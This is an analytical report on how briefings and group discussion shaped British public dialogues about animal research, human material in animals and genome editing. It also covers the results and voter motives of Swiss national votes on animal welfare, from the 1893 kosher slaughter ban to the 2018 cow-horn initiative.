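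Visible human features also disturbed people. Human hair, skin or limbs on an animal caused distaste, as did a dog with a human eye, but a human liver inside a mouse did not. Participants knew this was inconsistent and had trouble defending it. They could picture a hand but not a liver, and they told species apart largely by appearance. Yet 51 per cent of survey respondents accepted the use of human skin cells, more than accepted any internal organ on the list. The revulsion seems to depend on having a picture in mind, and "skin cells" probably made respondents think of a laboratory dish rather than a monkey with human skin.

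### Suffering and species

Many participants insisted on discussing animals, even though the organisers wanted to discuss human material. Ipsos MORI had not set out to study attitudes to animal research in general, and facilitators kept steering the groups back to the mixing of species. "You cannot see it separately," said one person in Newcastle. When given a case study, participants often asked first how scientists would treat the animal.

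Few participants thought that human material made laboratory animals suffer more than they already did. The exceptions were experiments that might cause a new kind of distress. Some reasoned that a monkey growing a human hand might not feel pain but might be disturbed by a body that did not match its sense of its own shape. A dog with a human eye might be unable to interpret what it saw.

Concern about suffering seldom led participants to reject research on animals containing human material. Outside the animal welfare group, only one participant called it wholly unacceptable. Others admitted, some without apology, that their approval contradicted their feelings about animals, and then asked for limits on the research. Members of the patient group were relieved that they did not have to make the decision, and a few would rather not have known about the experiments.

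Participants cared most about cats, dogs and monkeys, then farm animals, then rodents, amphibians and fish, and least about invertebrates. They gave emotions, personality and intelligence as reasons for protecting the first group, often with their own pets in mind. But when they believed animals were suffering, they generally objected to using farm animals and rodents too. "A mouse feels the same pain," one Londoner said. Killing an animal troubled participants less than keeping it in pain or prolonged distress, and some considered life in a laboratory to be suffering in itself.

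The survey asked which animals would be acceptable if they did not suffer severely. Fifty-two per cent accepted mice, 48 per cent fruit flies, 44 per cent fish, 41 per cent rabbits, 40 per cent monkeys, 38 per cent pigs, and 35 per cent cows and dogs. Beliefs about how much each animal can feel can't explain this order, since mice ranked above flies and monkeys above cows. Ipsos MORI suggested that people may be used to the idea of research on monkeys, or think them good stand-ins for humans, and may regard cows as food. The gap between mice and dogs was 17 points, about half the gap between rats and dogs in the 2018 survey of medical research. Ruling out severe suffering may have made species matter less, but the questions also differed in format. In 2010 people could answer that all the animals were acceptable, and 32 per cent did.

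### Who was missing and who gave way

The main groups contained a smaller share of likely objectors than the public does. According to the recruitment questionnaire, interviewers were to turn away active members of animal rights organisations and anyone who felt strongly that experiments on cells from human embryos are never justified. People who felt the same about experiments on mice went to the animal welfare group, as did those who ticked four or more items on a list that included ordinary actions such as buying cruelty-free products, signing a petition, giving to an animal charity and talking about animal welfare with friends. The main groups also excluded people who considered themselves very well informed about medical research, and the whole project excluded those with no interest in it.

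Ipsos MORI separated people with strong views from the main groups so that it could hear them properly without making them act as spokesmen for a cause. The animal welfare group developed the fullest case against the research. Its members argued that big companies would gain more than ordinary people, that prevention was better than cure, and that the dialogue was a way of making the research look legitimate. But they had two hours and no scientists to question, and the main groups never heard their arguments.

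Objectors who did get into the main groups presented their doubts hesitantly, as personal feelings, and many ended up agreeing with everyone else. Arguments for curing disease were familiar and hard to dispute. One woman in London held back complex religious views because she did not feel confident enough to explain them. In Newcastle, a forceful supporter wrote the closing presentation for the group with the most opposition. Participedia reports that several presentations, especially in Newcastle, resembled advertisements for the research, and that some presenters claimed a consensus that did not exist. Men in Newcastle also sometimes talked over women.

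In the survey, 51 per cent of men but only 37 per cent of women found the research acceptable, whereas men and women in the main dialogue groups gave similar answers at the end of the first day. Ipsos MORI thought that women had become more accepting as they learned more, and one woman from Newcastle said that she had completely reversed her position. But the screening or group pressure could also explain the similar answers, and 43 questionnaires are not enough to separate the three explanations.

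The scientists' influence is uncertain too. All six came from biomedical departments or a life science centre, and none was there as a specialist in animal welfare or ethics. The organisers had asked them to let people air false beliefs before correcting them, but the scientists tended to step in quickly. Participants told the evaluators that the scientists had kept to the facts, but some of the scientists worried that merely being there had introduced bias.

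The order of the examples may also have mattered. Ipsos MORI began with uncontroversial cases and left the provocative ones until the second day, and it acknowledged that this might have shifted people's limits without their noticing. The evaluators identified this gradual progression as one factor in why views had changed. After the first Newcastle meeting, the organisers changed the plan so that Londoners gave their first opinions before seeing any examples. The two cities still reached broadly the same conclusions, although London had more reservations. This is some evidence that early information didn't strongly influence the conclusions, but it doesn't show whether the order mattered, because both cities saw the extreme cases last.

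### The Academy's report and the Home Office guidance

The Academy's own report, *Animals containing human material*, published in July 2011, quoted participants and proposed three categories of experiment, which Faunalytics' *Animals Containing Human Material* reproduces. The great majority of experiments would go through the ordinary licensing system for animal research. A limited number would need extra scrutiny from a national expert body. A very narrow range should not take place for now, because the ethical concerns were very strong and the scientific case was too weak. In *UK scientists want human-animal tests monitored*, Cheng (2011) writes that Bobrow told reporters most of the research did not need tighter regulation.

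The sensitive areas matched those in the dialogue. Understanding Animal Research's *Animals containing human material* lists them as changes that might give an animal human-like brain function, procedures that might lead to the fertilisation of human eggs or sperm inside an animal, and features that people see as uniquely human, such as facial shape or speech. Participedia counts this as influence, and the dialogue did give the working group evidence on all three. But the organisers' briefing for the scientists, written before the workshops, had already listed brain tissue, reproductive tissue, human-like appearance and cognition as topics to discuss. Participants confirmed these existing concerns and showed how strongly they felt about each. The Academy also took seriously a possibility about the brain that many participants had dismissed as far-fetched.

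The government took more than four years to respond. In February 2016 the Home Office published *Guidance on the use of Human Material in Animals*, which adopted the three categories. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Government adopts Academy recommendations* quotes the Home Office's statement that the departments and regulators concerned had accepted the report's recommendations. The Animals in Science Committee serves as the national expert body. The guidance explains that experiments on animals need a Home Office licence, while an embryo in which human DNA predominates comes under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates embryo research. The law does not define "predominate", so the committee and co-opted experts consider difficult proposals case by case.

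The law already imposed part of the limit that participants supported most firmly. It is a crime to mix human and animal eggs and sperm without a licence from the embryo regulator, and nobody may place a mainly human mixed embryo in an animal. The legal tests described in the guidance do not cover some of their other wishes. Participants wanted to know who would profit and whether ordinary patients could afford the treatment, but the Home Office can license a project without an answer to either question.

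## Do information and discussion change people's judgment?

Lay people often change their minds about the use of animals when they learn more, but not always in the same direction. In the best-documented British case, participants became more favourable to animal research after a day of briefings. A week or two later, many turned against it again after watching an undercover film. None of the British dialogues and assemblies on animals had a comparison group of similar people who received no information, so none can prove what caused a change.

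### The 2013 dialogue on openness

After Ipsos MORI's 2012 survey found support for animal research had fallen, more than 50 organisations that fund, support or carry out such research agreed to write a Concordat, a voluntary agreement on what they would tell the public. They hoped openness would improve the debate and perhaps win back support. Understanding Animal Research, the sector's trade body, commissioned a public dialogue to find out what lay people meant by openness. The Medical Research Council and Sciencewise, a government-funded centre for public dialogue, provided most of the money.

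Ipsos MORI's *Openness in Animal Research* (2013) describes a public dialogue that held two day-long workshops each in London, Cardiff and Manchester. Recruiters approached people in the street and turned away experts and anyone active in animal rights or animal research. Fifty-four people came to the first workshop, where they took a quiz, read handouts and heard a presentation on the range of views about animal research. A specialist from the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, answered questions.

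Before the second workshop, participants either researched the subject or interviewed a friend or relative. They then watched interviews with a university, an association of medical charities and the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection (BUAV), which campaigned against animal experiments. They also saw training films of mild procedures, followed by footage that BUAV had shot secretly in British laboratories.

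Participants knew little about animal research at first. Many believed that scientists mostly tested cosmetics, or mostly used monkeys and other large animals. As they learned more on the first day, they became more favourable to animal research, a shift that Ipsos MORI attributed partly to familiarity. But most had assumed that laboratories retired their animals after an experiment, and they were concerned to learn that staff kill most of them. Many people kept talking about cosmetics testing even after facilitators told them that it was illegal throughout the European Union.

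The BUAV film made many participants angry, and many went back to opposing animal research. One Londoner felt the support built up on the first day had "evaporated", and others said they were "back to square one". After the first shock, many complained that they couldn't tell how typical the scenes were because they had never seen ordinary practice. Some pointed out that BUAV had edited the film to show the worst.

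*Evaluation of a Public Dialogue on Openness in Animal Research* (Bennett, 2014) adds that some participants thought everything in the film was malpractice. Many of the procedures were legal, including the decapitation of live mice, and a BUAV statement read out beforehand had said so. Participants who missed this could blame a few bad laboratories for legal procedures.

Of the 48 people who stayed to the end, 94 per cent told the evaluators that their views had been affected, and 59 per cent said they were likely to change something they did. These figures do not show whether people became more or less supportive of animal research. Someone who became more supportive on the first day and less supportive on the second could report a change and still hold their original opinion. Ipsos MORI described the shifts in words but did not count supporters and opponents at each stage.

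### What participants asked for and what they got

Most participants doubted they would ever look up the details of animal research, but they wanted them to be available to people who would. They asked each institution to publish how many animals it used, of which species, how much the animals suffered and how staff killed them. They also wanted to know whether researchers had used more animals than planned and how hard they had looked for alternatives. Participants thought the main question was how to weigh suffering against benefit, and felt they knew too little about either to answer it.

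Participants also wanted outsiders to check on laboratories, and the film strengthened this demand. Popular suggestions included paying animal welfare organisations to carry out inspections, using cameras for spot checks and protecting staff who reported wrongdoing. They also wanted the Home Office to put licence applications online for public comment before deciding on them.

Pound, a researcher at the University of Bristol, reports that participants were assured their views would influence the final Concordat. Bennett compared three versions of the text and found small changes. In the draft written before the dialogue, explanations of research "could" include images. In the next draft, this became "will where appropriate", but the final version went back to "could" after respondents to a later consultation objected. The accompanying guidance gained passages on participants' wish to know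 how many animals each organisation used and what it did to avoid repeating experiments.

The Concordat's drafters mainly thought the dialogue confirmed what they had already written. The 72 organisations that signed the Concordat in 2014 had no power over regulation, so the dialogue's organisers passed participants' views on that subject to the Home Office. Participants therefore had more influence on what laboratories would tell the public than on who would inspect the laboratories.

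Bennett judged the dialogue a success but criticised how rushed it was. The organisers had allowed two or three weeks to prepare the materials, but the work took about six. No specialist attended the second workshops, so the facilitators had to answer factual questions. Near the end, participants hurried through a list of about ten proposals. Facilitators marked the popular ones on a flipchart without taking a vote, so it is unclear whether quiet participants agreed, disagreed or had lost interest. Some outside organisations also thought that a ready-made list would steer participants, particularly so soon after the BUAV film.

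### Genome editing in farm animals

Genome editing means changing an animal's DNA at chosen points, for example to make it resistant to a disease. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2021), an independent research centre, reports on a first online dialogue on genome editing, in which 42 people attended three workshops. Participants judged uses of genome editing by whether they served the participants' wider aspirations.

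A larger dialogue followed in 2022, with 80 people attending four online workshops over six weeks and specialists joining at various points to provide information. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue on genome editing in farmed animals* (2022) reports that participants felt cut off from how farmers produced their food and admitted to protecting a "wilful ignorance" about it. Many at first found genome editing complex and difficult, but on reflection they thought it could sometimes be better than alternatives that required constant intervention. They saw most potential in uses that improved the animals' health, and less in uses that only raised output or made food cheaper.

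Discussion also gave participants new reasons for caution. They accepted that genome editing could often produce the same traits as conventional breeding, but they objected to using this comparison to present editing as ordinary farming, because they felt it dismissed valid questions. They tended to think it morally better to change the farming system than the animal, though many doubted the system would change.

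Two outlooks became dominant as the workshops went on. One stressed harm to animals and the environment, and the other affordable food and fair access to it. Many participants combined the two or moved between them, so their answers to a single question at the end could easily have reflected a passing emphasis rather than a settled view. The Nuffield Council's summary gives no figures for opinion before and after the workshops. It reports that many people resolved to choose their food more thoughtfully, but many also believed that regulators, not shoppers, should be responsible for standards.

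### The RSPCA's citizens' assembly of 2025

In 2025 the RSPCA paid for a citizens' assembly on animal welfare. Participedia reports that the organisers posted 15,600 invitations to households in England and Wales, but fewer than the expected 1 per cent replied, so they also emailed people on a database who had shown interest in similar events. They chose members to reflect the population in characteristics such as age, education and attitudes to animals, and used both sources to replace people who dropped out. The final 44 members met for about 25 hours between May and July and heard 18 expert speakers on pets, farming and wild animals.

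A recommendation needed the support of 75 per cent of the assembly's members, and most won more than 90 per cent. Members called for higher welfare standards on farms, welfare labels on food and a ban on shooting animals for sport. Many may have wanted these measures before they arrived, so this agreement does not show that the assembly changed anyone's mind.

The evidence of change is self-reported. In a survey after the assembly, members rated how likely they were to change their own behaviour at 6.9 out of 10 on average. The RSPCA's *Citizens' Assembly urges UK Government to act on animal welfare pledges* (2025) reports that many members' views evolved and that some had begun to eat fewer animal products. In *Why I'm telling government it's time to walk the walk*, one member, McKeown, describes feeling "more confident and informed" and thinking more consciously about animal welfare in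 daily life. But people who have just spent 25 hours discussing animal welfare may overestimate how much they will change, and nobody has published follow-up data on what they did.

### Visiting a farm and judging scientists' scores

A Canadian study by Ventura and colleagues (2016) came closer to measuring change directly, by questioning 50 people before and after a tour of a dairy farm with about 500 cattle. The visit eased some concerns, such as whether the cows had enough food and water and were treated gently. It reinforced or raised others, including the lack of pasture and the early separation of calves from their mothers. The tour could show visitors that the cows were well fed, but it gave them no reason to stop objecting to early separation. The visitors were already interested in the subject, and the study had no comparison group.

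The European Welfare Quality project, which developed a system for scoring animal welfare on farms, asked citizen juries to examine the scientists' scores. Such juries can show whether lay people and scientists share an idea of a good life for an animal, but they are less useful for finding out whether a briefing changes people's minds.

### Facts, trust and the group

Someone who leaves a dialogue with a new opinion may have learned a fact, come to trust or distrust the people involved, or gone along with the rest of the group. These causes are easy to confuse, but the difference matters to policymakers because an opinion based on a corrected mistake should be more likely to last after the dialogue than one based on liking a speaker.

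New facts matter most to people whose judgment rests on a mistake. Participants who oppose animal research because they think it is mainly for cosmetics have good reason to reconsider when they learn that it isn't. Facts may also strengthen opposition, for example when someone who objects to killing healthy animals learns how many of them laboratories kill.

Trust seems to explain much of the reaction to the BUAV film. The way researchers talked and behaved struck participants at least as much as the harm to the animals. Footage of callous staff is weak evidence about whether their experiments will help patients, yet it reduced support for the research. Participants had apparently accepted animal research partly because they assumed that decent people carried it out. Pleasant experts might raise support in the same way, without offering better arguments. This effect may have helped to keep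 support steady in the 2010 dialogue on human material in animals.

Group pressure is the hardest of the three to detect. Seven members of the RSPCA assembly said that some people spoke more than others, and suggested that facilitators should have been firmer with the more talkative members. A vote of more than 90 per cent may reflect real agreement, reluctance to stand out, or both. Private questionnaires before and after each discussion would help show which.

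Researchers could separate the three effects by randomly assigning people to four groups. One group would only read the briefing, another would also meet the specialists, a third would discuss the briefing with other participants, and a fourth would receive nothing. Everyone would privately answer the same questions at the start and end. The 2010 British survey made a similar comparison, but it tested only one added sentence and no discussion. Opinion also moved during the 2022 Swiss campaign on factory farming, when many influences reached voters at once.

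The reaction to the BUAV film is the best evidence in these dialogues that what participants were shown changed their judgment, because it came immediately and participants named the film as the reason. It isn't clear how much of the effect came from the images, the researchers' behaviour or the anger of other people in the room. The reaction was also recorded the same afternoon, so it may not have lasted.

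### Who chooses the witnesses and the question

Critics object that whoever pays for a dialogue can steer the answer by choosing the evidence and the question. The National Anti-Vivisection Society, Animal Aid and the Lord Dowding Fund, a research charity, refused to help with the 2013 dialogue because they did not want to appear to support its sponsors. Some campaigners called the dialogue a "PR exercise". BUAV asked that Ipsos MORI have the final say over the materials, but the client's oversight group kept that power. Ipsos MORI described this as its standard practice.

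The question was also narrower than many campaigners would have wanted. Facilitators tried to set aside whether animal research was right and asked how open laboratories should be about it, so a participant who wanted experiments to stop could only propose that the public should know more about them. Some participants were also suspicious, including a Londoner who asked, "Do they want to be liked?"

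Bennett replies that the oversight group included the RSPCA and agreed the materials by consensus, even though Understanding Animal Research chaired it. Outside groups commented on drafts, and 92 per cent of participants considered the information fair and balanced. Bennett also defends having only one specialist in the room, saying an industry representative and an abolitionist would almost certainly have had an uncontrollable argument.

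The 92 per cent figure is weak evidence of balance, because participants could not judge what the organisers had left out. Showing the BUAV film is better evidence, since a sponsor interested only in winning support would be unlikely to choose it, though BUAV had made the film a condition of its involvement. If this opponent had not insisted, participants might have kept the favourable views they formed on the first day.

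A wider range of overseers can reduce the risk. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue on genome editing and farmed animals* (2022) says that a supermarket executive, a farmers' union adviser, an animal breeder, a government official and an RSPCA scientist helped oversee the second genome editing dialogue. The dialogue's results did not simply suit supporters of the technology, and the Soil Association's *Major public dialogue must trigger government rethink on gene editing deregulation Bill* used them to argue against the government's plans to loosen the rules.

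The RSPCA, an animal charity, sponsored the 2025 assembly. It had invited the public to submit ideas online, tested them in a national poll and used the most popular to shape the assembly's agenda. People who send ideas to an animal charity probably care more about animals than most, although the poll may have corrected for some of this. The RSPCA's *Animal Futures* notes that several of the assembly's priorities match the charity's goals.

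However, members did not always follow the charity's policies. They wanted a new regulator for pets, whereas the RSPCA preferred to strengthen local enforcement and make existing schemes work. The assembly adopted 15 recommendations, but the RSPCA's table of "citizens' assembly recommendations" lists 16. The extra one, on using technology to monitor farm animals, had not won enough agreement to be a core recommendation. The RSPCA included it because it considered the subject important, and disclosed this in a footnote.

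## Which Swiss animal welfare votes have passed and which have failed?

Excluding the 2022 votes, Swiss voters have approved four of the nine main national proposals on animals and rejected five. Three of the four that passed came from the government and parliament. The fourth, a ban on slaughtering animals without stunning them first, was proposed by animal protection societies in 1893 and is the only popular initiative in the table that passed. Most of the figures come from Swissvotes, a database of federal votes at the University of Bern, and the rest from official results. A dash means the source gives no turnout.

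| Date | Proposal | Parliament's advice | Yes (%) | Turnout (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 1893 | Ban slaughter without prior stunning | No | 60.1 | about 48 | Passed |
| 2 December 1973 | Make animal protection a federal task | Yes | 84.0 | 35.0 | Passed |
| 3 December 1978 | Animal protection law | Yes | 81.7 | 43.3 | Passed |
| December 1985 | Abolish vivisection | No | 29.4 | – | Failed |
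| 16 February 1992 | Restrict animal experiments drastically | No | 43.6 | – | Failed |
| 17 May 1992 | Article on gene technology, with a clause on the dignity of living beings | Yes | 73.8 | – | Passed |
| 7 March 1993 | Abolish animal experiments | No | 27.8 | 51.2 | Failed |
| 7 March 2010 | Make every canton appoint a lawyer for animals | No | 29.5 | 45.2 | Failed |
| 25 November 2018 | Pay farmers whose cows and goats keep their horns | No | 45.3 | 48.3 | Failed |

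The 1893 turnout figure includes only valid votes because local officials in the canton of Graubünden failed to report blank and invalid ballots. The Federal Council complained about this at the time.

### The slaughter ban of 1893

Jewish law, like Muslim law, requires slaughterers to cut through an animal's windpipe and gullet without stunning it first. In *Debatte um ein Schächtverbot zwischen Tierschutz und Antisemitismus*, Bolliger (2010) traces the vote to disputes over this practice in several cantons. In 1886 the national board of the animal protection societies petitioned the government for a ban. The government commissioned a veterinary report and then accepted kosher slaughter as constitutional under certain conditions. Parliament agreed after Bern and Aargau appealed. In Geneva, Jews and animal protectionists reached a compromise, but the societies as a whole kept demanding a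 complete ban.

They turned to the popular initiative, which was introduced in this form in 1891, and theirs was the first. They paid collectors per signature and submitted 83,159 signatures after about six months. Their article prohibited slaughter without prior stunning for all livestock, with no exceptions. The Council of States, parliament's upper chamber, opposed it by 31 votes to 0, but the National Council opposed it by only 61 to 49.

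Supporters of the ban called kosher slaughter cruelty rather than worship, and argued that humanity required banning it. But according to the historian Krauthammer, whom Bolliger cites, an overwhelming number of expert reports had found no cruelty in it, and the campaigners responded by questioning the reports. Opponents, led by the former federal councillor Numa Droz, argued that the method was not cruel, that a ban would violate freedom of worship, and that rules for slaughterhouses did not belong in the constitution.

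The campaigners denied any antisemitic intent. The historian Mesmer concluded that, where the integration of Jews had caused tension, it was an obvious step for animal protection societies to take up kosher slaughter and exploit the public's latent antisemitism. Bolliger cites Krauthammer in support of this conclusion. Both historians' accounts allow that some supporters sincerely cared about animals. The societies in St Gallen and western Switzerland refused to join the agitation.

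Opponents clearly expected prejudice to matter. Jews had helped pay for the No campaign, and its organisers took care that the other side could not exploit this. Some defenders of kosher slaughter also looked down on Jews. A Catholic newspaper in Lucerne told readers that they were fighting for a constitutional principle which in this case had "a certain smell of garlic".

The results partly fit Mesmer's account. Aargau and Bern, the cantons behind the earlier appeal, voted 90 and 80 per cent Yes. In French-speaking Switzerland, Catholic and Protestant cantons alike voted No, and only 13 per cent of voters in Geneva supported the ban. But nobody surveyed voters in 1893, so we cannot know how many voted Yes out of concern for animals, how many out of hostility to Jews, and how many for both reasons.

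The ban won 11½ of what were then 22 cantonal votes, and newspapers argued over whether a majority required 12. The Federal Council held that if half-cantons counted separately, half a vote more than 11 was enough for a majority, and parliament agreed. In the half-canton of Nidwalden, 486 people had voted Yes and 362 No. If 63 of the Yes voters there had voted No, the initiative would have failed.

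The article applied to every slaughterer, but it most affected those who followed Jewish or Muslim rules. A popular vote offered Jews little protection against the majority's prejudice. The double majority requirement gives weight to small cantons, but it does little for a small religious community living among people who lose nothing from a ban. The 60 per cent in favour is also poor evidence of how much Swiss voters cared about animals' pain, because people hostile to Jews and people worried about cattle would have voted the same way.

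### Federal law and the dignity of living beings

In 1973 parliament proposed replacing the slaughter article with a general article on animal protection. According to *Tierschutz wird zur Bundessache* (Graf, 2010), only four cantons had modern animal protection laws at the time. The new article allowed the federal government to regulate how people keep, trade, transport, experiment on and slaughter animals. It covered only vertebrates and aimed to protect them from unjustified treatment that could cause suffering, pain or anxiety. Voters approved it easily. The slaughter ban stayed in force as a transitional clause, although the Swiss Federation of Jewish Communities objected that this would prejudge the future law.

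The federation turned out to be right. The animal protection law of 1978 kept the ban, and hardly anyone supported the federation's request to lift it. Citizens voted on the law only because a Geneva league against vivisection had demanded a referendum, the procedure for challenging a law that parliament has passed. The league thought the law too weak on experiments and farming. Menzi and Graf (2010) report in *Da lachen die Hühner* that parliament had upheld a ban on battery cages despite farmers' resistance, and that nearly all parties and most animal protection organisations recommended a Yes. The 18 per cent who voted No presumably included people who wanted less protection and people who wanted more.

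The constitutional clause on dignity began with an initiative against abuses of reproductive and gene technology in humans, which the magazine *Beobachter* submitted in 1987. As Hofmann explains in the political chronicle Année Politique Suisse, the government saw a problem in limiting the rules to humans, so it added animals and plants. The final text, in the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «gegen Missbräuche der Fortpflanzungs- und Gentechnologie beim Menschen»* (1991), requires the federal government to take account of the "Würde der Kreatur", literally the dignity of the creature, when it regulates the genetic material of animals, plants and other organisms.

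In May 1992, 74 per cent of voters accepted the article, which put the dignity of animals into the constitution but also dealt with test-tube fertilisation, embryo research and sperm donation. Dubach (2010), in *Der Souverän stellt Leitplanken für den technologischen Fortschritt auf*, describes opposition from liberals who found the rules too strict and from Christian, feminist and disability groups who found them too lax. Animals hardly figured in the debate, so the result does not show that these voters had considered animal dignity, let alone agreed on what it meant.

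The clause doesn't depend on sentience, since it covers plants. A draft article on Fedlex (2004), the official platform for federal law, would have protected the welfare and dignity of animals as "fellow creatures and sentient beings", but it never became part of the constitution.

### Three initiatives against animal experiments

The 1985 initiative to abolish vivisection lost in every canton, according to the Schweizer Parlament. Swiss Animal Protection, the main animal protection organisation, then proposed a milder version that would have banned experiments that cause pain, suffering or harm, but allowed parliament to write exceptions into law. Menzi (2010), in *Kein Abstimmungssieg, aber strengere Gesetze*, reports that opponents warned of incurable diseases and lost jobs, while supporters questioned whether the experiments worked.

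The milder initiative won 43.6 per cent of the vote in February 1992, 14 points more than the outright ban, and carried Zurich, Bern, Graubünden and one half-canton. Women, people under 30 and left-wing voters were the most favourable in a survey, but it overstated turnout by 13.5 points, according to a report on Swissvotes, partly because respondents felt pressure to say they had voted.

Before the vote, Parliament tightened the law to meet some of the campaign's demands and gave animal protection organisations seats on the commissions that review experiments. The organisers wanted more, so they kept their initiative on the ballot.

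A year later, a league of doctors proposed a total ban on animal experiments, arguing that medicines developed on animals were useless or dangerous to people. *Auch im dritten Anlauf keine «Abschaffung der Tierversuche»* (Menzi, 2010) reports that this went too far even for the animal protection organisations, and that the Greens were the only party to recommend a Yes. Support fell to 27.8 per cent. The survey after the vote found that attitudes had hardly changed since 1985, so the 1992 and 1993 results probably differed because the proposals did. Like respondents to the British surveys, many Swiss voters seem to have accepted animal experiments with conditions attached.

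### A lawyer for every abused animal

Swiss Animal Protection wanted every canton to appoint a lawyer to represent abused animals in criminal cases, since an animal, unlike the accused, can't hire one. Antoine Goetschel already did this job in Zurich. The National's *Swiss could grant legal aid to abused animals* reports that he could appeal against court rulings, and that the country would probably have needed 10 to 15 such lawyers, since small cantons could share one. According to Salon (2010), his cases included those of a woman with 149 cats and an angler who had kept a fish on the line too long.

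Supporters mainly argued that cantons did not enforce the existing law, and their best evidence came from Zurich. *Keine Fürsprecher tierische Ungerechtigkeit* (NZZ am Sonntag, 2005) reported 9.4 cruelty cases a year per 100,000 people in Zurich, while 14 cantons had fewer than three. Six cantons, including Geneva, had reported none, though some animals there were probably mistreated. The figures don't isolate the lawyer's influence, however, because a canton willing to create such a post may also have had more diligent police and vets.

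The Bundesrat (2008) replied that cantons were already free to appoint an animal lawyer, that only three had provided for one, and that requiring one would infringe their right to organise themselves. Farmers, hunters and pet breeders feared stricter rules. Goetschel, a supporter, put the cost at less than one franc per person a year, according to The Independent's *Swiss say no to animal lawyers*.

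No canton approved the 2010 animal welfare lawyer initiative. Even in Zurich, which already had such a lawyer, only 36.5 per cent voted Yes, according to the Federal Statistical Office's table *Tierschutzanwalt-Initiative*. Yet 83 per cent of Zurich's voters had approved the creation of that office in 1991, according to Ellner's *Die Stimme der Tiere verstummt* (2010). The two results may not conflict, because the 1991 vote applied only to Zurich, and someone content with Zurich's lawyer could still object in 2010 to forcing one on Uri.

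The Zurich branch of the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP) ignored this possibility. According to Luzerner Zeitung's *Der Tieranwalt ist vom Tisch* (2010), its president, Alfred Heer, declared that the office no longer had public support, and the party moved to abolish it. But Ellner reports that the cantonal parliament had just abolished it by accident, when members passed a revision of criminal procedure without noticing that it included the change. Goetschel had warned the initiative's organisers that they were putting the Zurich post at risk. From 2011 a lawyer in the cantonal veterinary office took over the cases.

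Tiana Angelina Moser, a Green Liberal member of parliament, said voters had rejected "this particular measure", not animal protection. She was a disappointed supporter of the measure, but the Zurich results make her interpretation plausible.

### Payments for horns

About three-quarters of Swiss cows have no horns, either because farmers remove them or because the animals are bred without them, according to Reuters' *Swiss voters reject initiative to end cow horn removal* (2018). The mountain farmer Armin Capaul wanted the government to pay farmers who let horns grow, since horned cattle need more room in loose housing, where they walk about freely. He and a fellow farmer first suggested a franc per animal per day to cover the cost. Their initiative, which voters rejected, set no amount and would not have banned dehorning.

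Supporters in parliament said nobody could deny that dehorning hurt. They added that cattle use their horns in social behaviour and to establish rank (Burger, 2019, *Behornte Kühe und Ziegen schaffen es nicht in die Bundesverfassung*). Opponents mostly raised issues other than pain. They regarded horns as a business decision for the farmer and warned that a farmer could collect the subsidy by tethering cattle instead of building a larger barn. Mechtenberg and colleagues found that voters hardly disputed the pain either.

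The official survey after this vote was VOTO, which had replaced VOX as the government-commissioned survey in 2016. Milic, Feller and Kübler (2019), in *VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 25. November 2018*, interviewed 1,513 citizens by telephone and asked voters to give their reasons in their own words. Animal protection or dignity was the main reason for 73 per cent of Yes voters. But only 9 per cent gave the pain or cruelty of dehorning as their first reason. Thirty-eight per cent cited the animal's dignity, often meaning simply that horns belong on a cow, and 7 per cent thought cows looked better with horns.

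So for many supporters, the vote was about what a cow should be, even though campaigners could have fought it over pain. Participants in the 2010 British dialogue had a similar idea of an animal's nature. Pain may still have mattered to Swiss Yes voters, since people may leave out of their answers what they take for granted.

Some No voters who objected mainly to the subsidy opposed farm subsidies in general, and others thought the farmer alone should decide. Another 19 per cent of No voters believed that horns had no place in the constitution. Fifteen per cent argued that the measure would harm the animals or that horned cows injure people. About 5 per cent gave reasons for voting Yes and had probably filled in the ballot wrongly. About 3 per cent of Yes voters had made the opposite mistake. Correcting both errors would have raised support by only about one percentage point.

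Voters rated the issue's importance at 4.5 out of 10, the lowest score since the VOTO surveys began. Early polls had shown a majority for the initiative, but support fell as the vote approached, which Burger notes is common with popular initiatives.

### What separates success from failure?

The results matched Parliament's advice in eight of the nine votes in the table. The exception was 1893, when voters overruled both chambers. A related vote in 2012 also fits the pattern. Milic and Widmer's *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 25. November 2012* reports that 68.3 per cent accepted a government-backed law on animal diseases, on a turnout of 26.9 per cent. But official support may be more a sign that the parties and interest groups already agree than a cause of success. Voters don't always follow their party's advice either. In 2018, 53 per cent of the SVP's supporters in the VOTO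 survey voted for the cow initiative, although the party had recommended a No. And because most Swiss initiatives on any subject fail, five defeats are weak evidence that voters are indifferent to animals.

Public expense explains the results less well. By Goetschel's estimate, the animal lawyers would have cost almost nothing, yet that proposal won 16 points less of the vote than the one for horn payments, which were openly a subsidy. Capaul's supporters had proposed to fund the horn payments by cutting other farm payments, but many voters still objected to the subsidy. A threat to health may matter more than money, which would explain why the two proposed bans on experiments did so much worse than the 1992 proposal to restrict them.

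Perhaps people protect animals more readily when others have to change. The slaughter ban fits this explanation, as does the 1978 law, which made egg producers give up their cages. The 2010 proposal for animal lawyers doesn't fit, because voters rejected it by more than two to one even though most had no reason to fear prosecution for cruelty.

Voters also don't ban a practice just because few people engage in it. Few Swiss people dehorn calves or experiment on mice, and the majority has refused to interfere with either. But farmers and researchers supply the public with milk and medicines, and voters could imagine losing something if they were restricted. In 1893 most voters had nothing similar to lose from a ban on kosher slaughter, and many distrusted the people who practised it. With only one such case, nobody can separate the effect of prejudice from the effect of the majority having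 nothing to lose.

The form of a proposal can put voters off. Some people voted No in 2018 because they didn't think horns belonged in the constitution. Droz's committee had earlier raised the same objection to a rule for slaughterhouses, but 60 per cent of voters chose to add one to the constitution.

### Fur, foie gras and fireworks

Campaigners have since turned to imports. An initiative to ban importing fur from animals treated in ways that Swiss law forbids collected 113,474 valid signatures by December 2023. The Federal Council sympathised with the aim but recommended a No, because it saw problems with trade law and thought the rule did not belong in the constitution. It proposed amending the animal protection law instead, according to the federal report *Indirekter Gegenvorschlag zur Volksinitiative «Ja zum Importverbot für tierquälerisch erzeugte Pelzprodukte (Pelz-Initiative)»* (2025).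 As in 1992, an initiative prompted a change to ordinary law before any vote.

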